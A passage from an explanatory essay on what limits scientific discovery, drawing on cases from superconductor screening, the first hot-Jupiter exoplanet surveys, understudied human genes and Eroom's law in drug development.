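Another problem with the made-up numbers is that they leave out the chance that the shelves held no record breaker. If the chance that they held one was only one in ten, the expected work needed to find one rises from 20 laboratory-years to 200. That is no longer a small effort, but twenty groups could complete it in ten years, and the search for better superconductors lasted longer than that.

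Such finds seem to be rare. After 2001, some groups began testing every black powder they could find, and the chemist Robert Cava told Weiss that in superconductivity "there's always more than one" example of anything that works. Yet magnesium diboride still has the highest transition temperature of any known conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure, according to *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (2025).

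A clever guess would have taken much less work than a screen, but only a few dozen metals form diborides, and a researcher could have tested them all in a couple of months. Testing only a sample would probably have failed, because physicists have found no comparable superconductor among the others. Matthias and Hulm tested several, and the results discouraged them from testing the rest. Screening doesn't require a theory of which compounds will work, but it must include those that everyone expects to fail.

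### What computers have found since

Researchers can now calculate the strength of the attraction between electrons in conventional superconductors. *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* uses such calculations for more than 20,000 metals to pick out two compounds of lithium and hydrogen with silver or gold as probably close to the practical limit. It concludes that conventional superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure is "extremely unlikely". Theory has predicted few superconductors, though it has had one big success with hydrogen-rich compounds, which superconduct at record temperatures but only under enormous pressure. The physicist Päivi Törmä, quoted in SciTechDaily's *The Search for Room Temperature Superconductors Just Got a Huge AI Boost*, says that researchers have found over 7,000 superconductors, mostly by luck, and predicted only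 about 20.

Törmä's consortium has now found two more superconductors. In *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to screen a family of compounds, made two of them and confirmed that both superconduct. The predicted critical temperatures were 3.37 and 1.88 K, and the measured ones were 0.81 and 0.95 K. The screen initially left out the second compound because a calculation suggested its crystal might be unstable.

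*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger search. An AI system screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of graphics-processor time and picked out 68,000 likely superconductors. The team highlights four new superconductors that it made and tested, with critical temperatures from 2.5 to 6.5 K. Another compound the system rated highly showed only a faint trace of superconductivity, probably because its vanadium atoms are magnetic, an effect the training data did not capture.

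None of these materials comes near 39 K, but there are 68,000 candidates. At 250 tests a year, testing them all would take one laboratory 272 years, or ten laboratories 27. In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025) found 773 candidates with calculated transition temperatures above 5 K, and their attempts to make some of them showed how difficult synthesis is. In this kind of search, experimental capacity is now the tighter limit. A better ranking would still help, because laboratories wouldn't need to test all 68,000 if the best ones were near the top.

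Other known compounds also remain untested. In an earlier stage of their work, Li and colleagues took about 72,000 known structures and kept the 1,524 with a predicted critical temperature above 4 K. They then searched the literature for each one and could not establish whether 981 of them, almost two thirds, superconduct.

Computers do much worse with new kinds of superconductor. In *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction*, Manium, Geisler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to collect data on 6,793 superconductors from published research, and trained another model to predict critical temperatures from chemical composition. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the family's average, the second model scored 0.78 for copper oxides when its training data included other copper oxides. The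 score fell to −10.2 when the researchers removed all copper oxides from the training data. The result was similar for the iron compounds.

The loss was smaller for the mostly conventional superconductors outside the special families, a group that presumably includes magnesium diboride. A computer search might therefore have found magnesium diboride early, but finding the copper oxides would still have required someone to try a material that the known examples gave no reason to try.

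## Giant planets close to their stars: a search designed around the wrong expectation

A physicist could have tested magnesium diboride in a day, but astronomers searching for planets around other stars needed years on large telescopes. On 6 October 1995, at a conference in Florence, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz of Geneva Observatory announced the first planet known to orbit a Sun-like star. It has at least 0.47 times the mass of Jupiter and orbits its star every 4.23 days, according to *51 Pegasi*, a notice of the discovery. Jupiter takes almost 12 years to orbit the Sun, and astronomers had wrongly assumed that giant planets elsewhere would be about as slow. By the time of the announcement, a Canadian team led by Bruce Campbell and Gordon Walker had spent 12 years measuring stars precisely enough to detect such a planet, and had not found one.

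### How a planet moves its star

A planet and its star circle their common centre of mass. The star's speed is the planet's speed multiplied by the ratio of the planet's mass to the star's. Jupiter travels at about 13 km/s and has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so it makes the Sun move at about 13 m/s. A distant astronomer would see the Sun approach for six years and then recede for six. This motion slightly shifts the dark lines in a star's spectrum, towards blue as the star approaches and towards red as it recedes.

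If the orbit is circular, the star's velocity swings to either side of its average by

*K* = 28.4 m/s × (*m* × sin *i*) × *P*^(−1/3) × *M*^(−2/3)

where *m* is the planet's mass in Jupiters, *P* is its period in years, *M* is the star's mass in Suns, and *i* is the tilt of the orbit. If we see the orbit edge-on, sin *i* is 1, and if we see it face-on, sin *i* is 0 and the star doesn't seem to move at all. Since astronomers usually don't know the tilt, the swing gives them only a minimum mass.

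For Jupiter, *P* is 11.9 and its cube root is 2.28, so *K* is 28.4/2.28, or about 12.5 m/s. For the planet of 51 Pegasi, *P* is 0.0116 and the star has about 1.1 times the Sun's mass, so *K* is about 28.4 × 0.47 × 4.42 × 0.94, or 55 m/s. Mayor and Queloz measured 59 ± 3 m/s, and later measurements gave about 56 m/s.

For a planet of a given mass, a period a thousand times shorter makes the swing ten times larger. Giant planets in orbits of a few days, which astronomers now call hot Jupiters, are therefore much easier to detect this way than copies of Jupiter.

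### Struve's proposal

Otto Struve, an astronomer at Berkeley, suggested looking for giant planets close to their stars in a short 1952 paper, reprinted in Cosmic Reflections' *Otto Struve & Exoplanets, 1952*. He knew that some stars have companion stars very close to them, and he saw no compelling reason why a planet could not be equally close. A planet at a fiftieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun would orbit in about a day. If it had Jupiter's mass, it would make its star move back and forth at up to 200 m/s. Struve thought the most powerful spectrographs might just detect this motion, and that a planet ten times as heavy would be very easy to find. He also pointed out that some of these planets would pass in front of their stars and dim them by about 2%.

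The astronomer Joshua Winn, quoted in Cosmic Reflections, says Struve's paper did not influence anyone who later searched for planets. He thinks astronomers could probably have found 51 Pegasi's planet in the early 1960s. That date looks too early, because even in the early 1970s a good velocity measurement typically had an error of about 1 km/s, according to Walker (2008) in *The First High-Precision Radial Velocity Search for Extra-Solar Planets*.

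More observations can make up for a large error, but the number needed grows with the square of the error. According to *Exoplanet Detection Methods* (2012), the signal-to-noise ratio for a circular orbit is roughly √(*N*/2) × *K*/*σ*, where *N* is the number of observations, *K* is the semi-amplitude of the star's velocity, and *σ* is the error of each observation. If a convincing detection needs a ratio of 5, an astronomer with an error of 1 km/s would need over 14,000 observations of 51 Pegasi. An error of 200 m/s would reduce this to about 575, and an error of 13 m/s to three, though in practice it takes about a dozen to work out the period.

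Mayor's earlier instrument, CORAVEL, had an error of about 300 m/s. It measured 51 Pegasi 26 times over more than 12 years without showing any sign of the planet. A search like the one Struve proposed could have found only much heavier planets in such orbits in the 1950s, and these have turned out to be even rarer than hot Jupiters. The last thing astronomers needed to find an ordinary hot Jupiter was probably a way to measure velocities to within a few tens of metres per second. They had one by about 1980, so the lag was about 15 years rather than the 43 since Struve's proposal.

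### Twelve years of looking for another Jupiter

Campbell and Walker got this precision by passing starlight through a cell of hydrogen fluoride gas. The gas adds dark lines of known wavelength to the spectrum, and the team measured the star's lines against them. Walker admits that the first test, in December 1978, was "quite unsafe". Hydrogen fluoride is toxic. It also attacks glass, so the cell had plastic windows, which warped when the team heated the cell to 100 °C.

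From 1980 the team used a safer cell on the 3.6-metre Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope. The error in their velocity measurements was usually 10 to 15 m/s. A velocity of 10 m/s shifted the spectrum by 0.006 of the width of one detector element. The final analysis covered 22 roughly Sun-like stars, although some accounts give 20. Walker lists 1,151 observations, or four to five per star per year.

The schedule followed from the theory of how planets form. Theorists thought that a giant planet had to begin as a core of ice and dust. Ice grains survive only at or beyond about five times the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, where an orbit takes more than ten years. Tracking such a slow orbit doesn't require observing the star every night. The committee that allocated telescope time gave the team only three or four two-night runs a year, which Walker attributes to the assumption that other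 planets would resemble Jupiter.

A search that could show nothing for a decade produced few papers and therefore attracted little funding. Campbell could not find a permanent post and left astronomy's first precise planet search before it ended. The team sent its final results to *Icarus* partly because the journal charged no publication fee.

Because of the same expectation, the team searched its data for circular orbits with periods of years. In 1995 it reported no strong evidence of any. Walker later wrote that, with only a few observations of each star a year, they had "little chance of detecting closely bound systems like 51 Peg".

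This is perhaps too modest. A hot Jupiter like that of 51 Pegasi would have given a star's measured velocities a scatter of about 42 m/s (59/√2), over three times the error of a single measurement. With some 50 observations, the team would almost certainly have noticed that the velocity was varying, even if the observations were too far apart to give the period easily. They might still have attributed the variation to activity on the star's surface, as they did for some stars with unusually variable velocities. One of these, κ¹ Ceti, varied enough that later astronomers could not rule out a giant planet close to it.

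In 1988 they reported that the star γ Cephei probably had an unseen companion with a period of 2.7 years. Four years later they decided that the star's own activity was a slightly more plausible explanation. A team in Texas followed the star for another decade and confirmed in 2003 that the companion was a giant planet. The delay in this case came from how astronomers interpreted a result they already had.

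### Other searches before 1995

At least one team between Struve and Mayor did ask the right question and looked for planets in short orbits. *Exoplanet Detection Methods* describes how, in 1984, David Latham of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics and the Israeli astronomer Tsevi Mazeh examined about three dozen small, cool stars for massive planets with short periods, but found none.

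Latham's team then reduced its spectrograph's error to about 100 m/s. On the first night with the improved instrument, the team observed a few stars used as velocity standards, and the velocity of one of them, HD 114762, was off by 390 m/s. The star's velocity turned out to swing by 530 m/s every 84 days, which implied a companion with at least 11 times Jupiter's mass. In 1989 the team called the companion a "probable brown dwarf", an object between a planet and a star, but said it might be a giant planet.

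Mayor (2019) explains in *Plurality of Worlds in the Cosmos* that the companion found in 1989 is really a small star, because measurements by the Gaia satellite later showed that we see its orbit almost face-on, so sin *i* is very small. Nobody knew this at the time, and the find gave astronomers a possible giant planet in an orbit far shorter than Jupiter's. Mayor had contributed CORAVEL data to the discovery, and he says in Scientific American's *20 Years Later* (2015) that it made him realise his group was not far from being able to detect planets.

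Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler, in California, were closer to a discovery. In 1992 they announced a survey of 70 nearby stars, using a cell of iodine instead of hydrogen fluoride, with an initial error of 25 m/s. 51 Pegasi was not on their list. Mayor says in The Philanthropist's *Our discovery was completely abnormal* that by 1995 Marcy and Butler had about five years of measurements but had not studied the velocities. They believed that giant planets take years to complete an orbit, so they did not think a team that started later could overtake them.

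### How Mayor and Queloz found one

Mayor and Queloz did not expect hot Jupiters either. In *51 Pegasis b, and the Exoplanet Revolution*, Queloz (2019) recalls Mayor telling him not to expect any planets for his doctorate, because finding one would take years. In 1980, theorists Peter Goldreich and Scott Tremaine had worked out how a young planet could migrate through the disc of gas around its star, which could bring a giant planet close in. But according to Mayor, nobody had used this theory to plan observations.

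The Geneva survey, which began in spring 1994, looked for brown dwarfs as well as planets. Mayor had studied double stars for 15 years and wanted to extend that work to much lighter companions. He says he had no expectation of what he would find. This probably helped, because double stars can orbit each other in a few days, so a short period alone would not seem absurd to someone who studied them.

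The survey's design helped more. Mayor and Queloz deliberately chose a much larger sample than Campbell and Walker's, 142 stars. They had seven nights at the telescope every second month, long enough to follow a complete four-day orbit. Their new spectrograph, ELODIE, came with software that calculated each velocity shortly after the observation, so Queloz could see that something was odd before the survey ended.

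Mayor and Queloz were also a little lucky, because 51 Pegasi was one of 24 bright stars that Queloz observed more often than the rest to check that the instrument was stable. When the star's velocity kept changing, he panicked, thinking the spectrograph or the software was faulty. He had calculated a first orbit by January 1995. The star was then too close to the Sun in the sky to observe, so he and Mayor waited until July to check that the pattern had continued.

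### What happened after the announcement

Marcy and Butler quickly confirmed the planet with their own telescope. They then went back to their stored measurements and announced two more planets on 17 January 1996, a little over three months after the Florence conference. These had periods of about 117 days and three years, so they were not hot Jupiters. Astronomers found several planets with short periods in the following months. Queloz counts eight planets found by about the end of 1998, three of them hot Jupiters.

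Many astronomers remained sceptical for years. Some suggested that 51 Pegasi was pulsating, which would also shift its spectral lines. Two teams settled the matter in late 1999, when they independently saw a different hot Jupiter pass in front of its star, HD 209458, and dim it as Struve had predicted. By 2001, the European Southern Observatory put the number of candidate planets at 63.

Marcy and Butler found planets quickly in early 1996 because they already had the data. Until then, they had lacked a reason to analyse it urgently. The later growth in discoveries is weaker evidence about what had held astronomers back, since it also depended on new surveys and instruments, which the first discovery had made much easier to fund.

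### Whether twenty stars were enough

Hot Jupiters are rare, so this case may not be simply another failure to choose the right question. About 1% of Sun-like stars, or somewhat fewer, have one. The Geneva survey's first result, one in 142, is consistent with this, though one planet is too few to estimate the share well. If a fraction *f* of stars have a hot Jupiter, a survey of *n* stars has a chance of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* of including at least one such star.

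| Survey | Stars | Chance if 1% have one | Chance if 0.5% have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Walker | 22 | 20% | 10% |
| Marcy and Butler, as first announced | 70 | 51% | 30% |
| Mayor and Queloz | 142 | 76% | 51% |

The chance that none of Campbell and Walker's 22 stars had a hot Jupiter was at least 80%, so they would probably have found none even if they had been looking. Both *Exoplanet Detection Methods* and *Radial velocity technique* (2024) conclude that Campbell and Walker's instrument was precise enough to detect one but their sample was too small. The claim that they lacked only the right question is therefore wrong, at least for the stars they observed.

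A team that expected short orbits would have watched different stars. About a dozen observations are enough to find a hot Jupiter, but Campbell and Walker made about 52 of each star. Spreading their 1,151 observations over 96 stars, with 12 for each, would have given them a 62% chance of including a hot Jupiter if 1% of stars have one, or 38% if 0.5% do. Doubling the survey to 44 stars, with 52 observations each, would have given them a 36% or 20% chance in the same two cases. By this estimate, redirecting the observations would have helped more than doubling them, but neither would have made success certain.

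This assumes that the team could have observed 96 stars with the same equipment. Walker says the list was "necessarily small" because the hydrogen fluoride lines cover only a narrow band of wavelengths, so the team could use only a little of each star's light. Winn instead blames the committee, and thinks Walker would surely have found a hot Jupiter in the 1980s if it had let him observe more stars.

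The limit on brightness would have mattered less in a search for hot Jupiters, because their larger signal can be detected with less precise measurements. An error of 25 m/s would have been good enough with 12 observations per star. Walker says that once the team had improved its detector, the error depended mainly on the amount of light. If so, accepting an error of 25 m/s instead of 13 would have let the team observe similar stars 1.9 times as far away in the same time. There are about seven times as many stars within that distance. Other sources of error would have reduced the gain, but 96 stars seems plausible.

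### A new spectrograph and scarce telescope time

Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* credits the discovery of 51 Pegasi b to the new spectrograph, and the timing fits that account well. ELODIE began work in 1994, and Queloz had worked out the planet's orbit by January 1995, even though he and Mayor, like most astronomers, expected giant planets to orbit slowly.

ELODIE's error was about 13 m/s, no better than what Campbell and Walker had achieved in the 1980s, but it used far more of the light. It recorded wavelengths from 390 to 681 nanometres, a range about 29 times as wide as the hydrogen fluoride band, and combined some 5,000 spectral lines into one velocity. It could therefore measure much fainter stars in less than half an hour each. The new instrument mattered mainly because it increased experimental capacity, letting astronomers survey more stars.

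Mayor's group also had more telescope time, with seven nights every second month, or 42 a year, while Campbell and Walker had six to eight. Part of the difference came from who built the instruments. Mayor told The Philanthropist that astronomers normally have to fight for three or four nights on a large telescope, but that his group later received 500 nights on one in Chile in return for building its spectrograph. Astronomers who only wanted to use somebody else's telescope had much less time to try something unlikely to work.

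Committees also ration time according to what they expect a project to find. If every giant planet takes ten years to orbit its star, giving a team 40 nights a year instead of eight won't let it see a full orbit any sooner. Campbell and Walker would have had a much better argument for more nights if they had been searching for planets with periods of a few days, because they could have promised results within a week.

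## Human genes that few laboratories study

Most papers on human genes are still about a minority of genes that were already well known before the Human Genome Project finished reading the DNA sequence in 2003. Biologists who study human genes have less reason to wait for equipment than astronomers, who have to share a few large telescopes. A single experiment can now measure nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human genes that carry instructions for making proteins.

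Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, counted the papers on each gene. Most genes have tens or low hundreds. A few, such as TP53, which helps prevent cancer, have thousands, and some of these have more than ten thousand.

Nobody can calculate a discovery lag for the neglected genes, as one can for magnesium diboride, because nobody knows what studying them would reveal. One can still ask why laboratories rarely study them and whether running more experiments would change that.

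### What predicts the number of papers on a gene

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues combined data on human genes from 36 sources. They described each gene by 430 physical, chemical and biological properties, none of which measures scientists' opinions of it. They then trained a machine-learning model on 90% of the genes, used it to predict the number of papers on each gene in the other 10%, and repeated this at least 400 times with different splits.

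The predicted and actual numbers had a rank correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked every gene correctly, and 0 that it did no better than chance. Fifteen properties accounted for almost all of the model's accuracy. They include how much RNA and protein cells make from the gene, how long the gene is, how sensitive it is to mutations, and whether its protein carries a signal that sends it into the cell's export system.

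Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study by traditional methods. Before they had the genome sequence, for example, they often found a gene by first purifying its protein, which is much easier if cells make a lot of it.

The predictions improve when the model also includes some history:

| Information given to the model | Rank correlation with the number of papers |
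|---|---|
| The 15 most useful properties | 0.61 |
| All 430 properties | 0.64 |
| All 430, plus the year of the first paper on the human gene | 0.75 |
| All 430, plus the years of the first papers on the matching genes in other species | 0.81 |
| All 430, plus the number of papers on those matching genes | 0.87 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks because biologists often study a gene in mice to learn about the human version. The number of papers on the mouse gene is therefore almost a second measure of interest in the human gene.

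Genes that biologists studied early still attract more research. The 16% of genes they had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, about five times as much per gene as the rest. The pattern appears even among closely related genes. The first numbered member of a gene family, such as AKT1, usually has more papers than the second, AKT2. Stoeger and colleagues found only six genes whose share of papers had recently risen sharply, and in each case researchers had just recognised that the gene mattered in medicine.

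Some genes get little study partly because biologists found the most important ones first. The most-studied genes are three to five times as likely as others to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or a low tolerance for damaging mutations. But they get about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones. This gap doesn't prove that anyone has chosen badly, because it can make sense to concentrate on the genes most likely to be important. It makes less sense after several thousand papers on the same gene, when the next paper will probably add much less than a first serious study of another gene.

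Funding follows the same pattern. A gene's properties and history together predict how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends on it, with a correlation of 0.70. Known links between genes and diseases alone give a correlation of only 0.43, and adding them to the other information raises 0.70 to just 0.73. Even the 0.43 may be inflated, since heavily studied genes also collect more recorded links to diseases.

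The model could use only the 12,948 genes with complete data. A third of the named genes lacked at least one measurement, and those genes tended to have fewer papers about them, so the results are weakest for the most neglected genes.

### Where the little-studied genes drop out

A genome-wide experiment ought to help neglected genes, because it tests all of them without anyone having to choose. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, followed genes through 909 studies of this kind to find out where they disappear. The studies used four methods:

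- 450 compared the DNA of many people to find genes linked to a trait or disease.
- 296 pulled a protein out of cells and identified the other proteins attached to it.
- 148 measured which genes became more or less active under some condition.
- 15 used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable genes across the whole genome and see which ones mattered.

A gene that gives a statistically significant result in such an experiment is called a hit. Little-studied genes could disappear because they are rarely hits, because the researchers who find them don't pursue them, or because later researchers ignore them. To distinguish these explanations, Richardson and colleagues compared the hits from each study with the genes named in the title or abstract of its paper, and then with the genes named in papers that cited it.

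The 148 studies of gene activity identified 18,295 genes as hits at least once. As a group, these genes were no better studied than human genes in general, so the experiments had not missed the little-studied ones. Only 161 of the hits were named in the studies' titles or abstracts, and these were far better known. The 1,678 papers that cited the studies named 692 of the hits, which were about as well known as the 161. The CRISPR studies produced 9,268 hits and named 18 of them.

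The drop from 18,295 to 161 means little by itself. Over nine tenths of all protein-coding genes were hits in at least one of the studies, so a single hit is a weak clue, and an abstract has room for only a few genes. The important result is that the researchers named far more genes from the most-studied fifth than they would have by picking hits at random. This held when Richardson and colleagues took only one gene from each abstract. It also held when they measured how well studied a gene was by papers published before 2003, except in the small group of CRISPR studies.

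The pattern is different in the studies that compared people's DNA. The typical hit in those studies was already better studied than 75% of genes, and the typical hit named in an abstract was better studied than 85%. So most of the bias towards well-studied genes was present before researchers chose which hits to name in the abstract. One possible cause is that long genes collect more hits in these studies, and a gene's length also helps predict how much it is studied.

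In the other methods, the little-studied genes seem to drop out between the experiment and the paper. By then the researchers already have these genes on their list and don't need another genome-wide experiment. The loss looks like question selection, but it could also have an experimental cause. An abstract usually describes the genes that the team went on to examine more closely in the laboratory, and a team may pass over an unfamiliar gene because it would be hard to examine.

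### Whether neglected genes are harder to study

Eswaran and colleagues give some support to this explanation. They compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample of genes ranked below 10,000th. Cells make less RNA from the neglected genes, with a median of 5.5 units averaged across tissues, compared with 21.1 for the most-studied genes. The neglected genes are also more often active in only a few tissues and more often evolutionarily young.

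These properties could make experiments harder. A young gene may have no counterpart in flies or mice, so biologists can't use the cheapest way to find out what happens when it is missing. A gene active in only one part of the body may have no visible effect in the cells that laboratories usually grow. Stoeger and colleagues likewise found that genes with no counterpart in the usual laboratory animals have fewer papers written about them.

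However, these properties explain only a modest part of the imbalance. Eswaran and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 17,353 genes, using each gene's age, its average activity and how narrowly it is confined to certain tissues. Activity had the strongest effect, with a coefficient of 0.209 on a logarithmic scale, so a gene one standard deviation more active than another has about 1.6 times as many papers (10^0.209). A difference of four standard deviations, which covers nearly the whole range, corresponds to only about seven times as many papers, while the most famous genes have at least a hundred times as many as a typical gene.

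This study did not directly measure how hard these genes are to work with. The claim that they are hard is an inference from their biology, which may leave out other obstacles. The sample also excluded neglected genes with fewer than ten papers, which might be the hardest of all.

Stoeger and colleagues estimated that 27% of human genes had never received the equivalent of one full paper, when credit for papers covering many genes is divided among those genes. For 83% of these little-studied genes, public databases already held data that could help researchers plan an experiment, and for a quarter there were at least three types of data. Researchers therefore have a starting point for studying most of these genes, though the work may still be difficult.

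The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a disease in which the lining of the bowel becomes inflamed. It also turns up unusually often in studies of gene activity. Yet nobody followed it up until shortly before 2018, when researchers pulled its protein out of cells to see what was attached to it. They found that the protein helps control the stability of the junctions that hold cells together in tissues such as the lining of the gut.

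Difficulty therefore seems to explain quite well which genes biologists studied first, but less well why they kept studying them. The period since 2000 is a rough test of what more research capacity would do. The number of biomedical papers published each year roughly doubled between 2000 and 2015, but the additional papers were mostly on the same genes, and attention remained as unequally divided among genes as before. The share of genes that had been the subject of focused studies grew only at a constant rate. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at that rate, it would take at least another five decades to study all genes properly.

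### Missing antibodies and other reagents

A biologist who wants to study one protein usually needs an antibody that sticks to that protein and nothing else, so she can see where the protein is in a cell and how much there is. She may also need a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that makes cells produce the protein, or a chemical compound that switches the protein on or off. She can order these from a catalogue if the gene is well studied, but if few laboratories have worked on it, she may have to make them and check that they work before she can begin.

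Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors that other researchers had suggested as reasons for neglect. Of these, 33 were related to whether a hit appeared in the title or abstract for at least one of the four methods. Among the yes-or-no factors, the most informative was whether a plasmid for the gene was available from AddGene, a repository that shares plasmids between laboratories. In the studies of gene activity, a hit was about four times as likely to appear in the title or abstract if a compound was known to affect it.

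The lack of reagents is probably both a cause and a result of the neglect. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the availability of plasmids may simply reflect how many groups already work on a gene, because laboratories make plasmids for the genes they study and then deposit them. These reagents then make the genes easier to study, so more people choose them.

The shortage of reagents limits the experiments a laboratory can run when it starts on a new gene. If making and testing an antibody takes a year, the laboratory will get few results in that year, however good its question is. But the field could have made different reagents with the same money, so the limit each laboratory faces today is partly the result of what biologists chose to study twenty or thirty years ago.

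Choosing better questions would not bring benefits immediately. A laboratory that switches from TP53 to an unstudied gene will at first run fewer experiments per year. Some of the preparation is needed only once, though, because the next laboratory can use the same antibody. No single team has much reason to fund tools that mostly help its competitors, so developing them is a good use of public money.

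### Discovery as a network of links

The same conservatism appears outside genetics. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) modeled biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, linking two molecules when both appeared in the same article or patent. In this model, an experiment is an attempt to find a link, which may be new or already known.

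Researchers used millions of articles published over 30 years to work out how scientists choose what to study. Scientists mostly stay close to central, well-studied molecules, and a field becomes more conservative as it ages. The team then tested thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer and judged each by the number of experiments it needed to uncover a given share of the network. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the more efficient strategies involved taking more risks as the field aged and looking for links between more distant molecules.

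A small example with invented numbers shows why age matters. Suppose a field contains 1,000 links, and each experiment reveals one of them, possibly one already found. If *n* experiments fall at random on a group of *L* links, the chance that they all miss a particular link is about e^(−*n*/*L*). Scientists could spread their experiments evenly or aim 90% of them at the 100 most popular links.

| Links to uncover | No repeats at all | Spread evenly at random | 90% aimed at the popular links |
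|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 50 experiments | 51 | 64 |
| 500 (50%) | 500 experiments | 693 | about 5,290 |

At first, concentrating on popular links is almost as efficient as spreading the work evenly. Later, nearly all experiments repeat known results, and scientists need over seven times as many experiments as they would with an even spread. In a real young field, concentrating may even be the better plan, because well-connected molecules are more likely to have further links. The same strategy can therefore work well for the first generation of scientists but be very wasteful by the third.

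By the test used for the other cases, scientists in the mature field would gain more from redirecting their experiments than from doubling them. With twice the budget, they would still be more than three times slower than the scientists who spread their work evenly.

The network leaves out differences in the resources that experiments require and in the importance of the links they test. A test of two unfamiliar molecules may require new reagents, while a test of two familiar ones may take an afternoon. A link that leads to a treatment is worth more than hundreds that lead nowhere. The data also come from published work, so most failures are missing. If ten laboratories have tested a pair of molecules and found nothing, but never published, the pair looks like an unexplored opportunity. Some of the repetition that Rzhetsky and colleagues count as waste may also be useful, since surprising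 results often need checking.

For these reasons, the model is better evidence of the direction of the mistake than of its size. A fair estimate of the possible gain would have to treat unfamiliar experiments as needing more resources and give more weight to important links than to trivial ones.

### Why scientists stay with familiar molecules

Scientists may have good personal reasons for a strategy that slows discovery overall. In a related analysis, also described by UChicago Medicine, Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans found that scientists were six times as likely to do repeat research as to create a new link between chemicals. The ratio hardly changed in 25 years, although the number of possible new links grew enormously. Papers with new links received more citations on average, and winners of major prizes had made such links more often than other scientists. But citations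 to these papers also varied more, and the three researchers concluded that the extra reward does not make up for the extra risk.

This can be true even if the risky project is better on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a paper that earns 10 citations, and a risky one has a 40% chance of producing a paper that earns 30. The risky project brings 12 citations on average and the safe one brings 9. But a young researcher who has time for three projects and needs two papers to get her next job has a 97% chance of getting them with three safe projects and only a 35% chance with three risky ones. A researcher with a permanent post doesn't have to meet that threshold, so he can choose projects by their average.

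The evidence on genes fits this fairly well. Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations since 2001, so readers don't seem to value a paper less because its gene is unusual. Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists who had published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead a research group. Most of the disadvantage was confined to that fifth, and scientists who worked on moderately popular genes were almost as likely to do so as those who worked on the most popular ones.

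These two results are compatible because citations are measured only for projects that ended in a paper, while projects that produce no paper also hurt a scientist's career. The career result is only a correlation, however. The scientists who ended up with obscure genes may have already had less support or worked in smaller laboratories, and would have had worse prospects whichever genes they studied.

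In genome-wide studies, Richardson and colleagues found no clear relation between citations and the popularity of the genes. Researchers who run such studies have little to gain or lose by naming an obscure gene in the abstract. A familiar gene is easier to explain to a reviewer, which may be enough to lead them to name it instead.

Evans suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding people independently of their projects so that they can spread the risk over several. A group of twenty can survive a few failures a year that would end the career of someone working alone.

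### Attempts to change the pattern

Grants intended for exploration have not done enough to shift research toward little-studied genes. Some NIH grants support exploratory research and don't ask for preliminary data, so they should suit work on unstudied genes. But Stoeger and colleagues found that the papers from these grants were distributed across genes in almost the same way as the rest of the literature, where 5% of genes account for half of the publications. Grants for innovative research and for training did no better. Earlier results remain an advantage even when a grant doesn't formally require them.

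Publishing a list of promising genes doesn't guarantee that anyone will study them. An NIH initiative identified a set of genes as promising targets for treating Alzheimer's disease, but Richardson and colleagues report that 44% of them had never appeared in the title or abstract of any paper on the disease.

A more direct approach is to supply what the neglected genes lack. In 2014 the NIH began Illuminating the Druggable Genome, a programme that produced data and reagents for little-studied members of three families of proteins that drugs can often affect. Stoeger and colleagues published a guide to the existing data on each gene and a list of genes that look important and accessible but have fewer papers than expected. Richardson and colleagues built a free program, *find my understudied genes*, for scientists who have just finished a genome-wide experiment, the stage at which most of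 the neglected genes drop out. It takes their list of hits and helps them find neglected genes that their laboratory is equipped to follow up.

Counts by Eswaran and colleagues show that the imbalance was still very large in 2026. These counts are a poor measure of recent progress, though, because they include every paper ever published on a gene. A gene with 20 papers that started to gain another 20 every year would need about 500 years to reach 10,000. Testing whether the programmes are working would require measuring the share of each year's new papers that are about genes with few earlier papers, and comparing genes that received new reagents with similar genes that did not.

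The choice of genes to study also affects which treatments people try to develop. Among genes with a known role in disease, the properties that predict when biologists first reported a gene also predict whether anyone has developed a drug against it. Vasan and colleagues found the same preference for familiar targets in clinical trials.

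## Drug discovery: more tests, fewer drugs per dollar

Drug companies share the geneticists' preference for familiar proteins, but they can also run far more experiments than they used to. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Between the mid-1990s and about 2010, the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold. If discovery depended mainly on the number of experiments, new drugs should have become much cheaper to find.

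In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) estimate that research spending per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation.

### Eroom's law

In 2012, Jack Scannell, who then analysed drug companies for investors, and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law. The name is Moore's law backwards, because computer chips had improved exponentially while drug research had become exponentially less efficient. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over sixty years, that is a fall of 2^(60/9), or about a hundredfold, which Scannell also reports in a later essay for the OECD.

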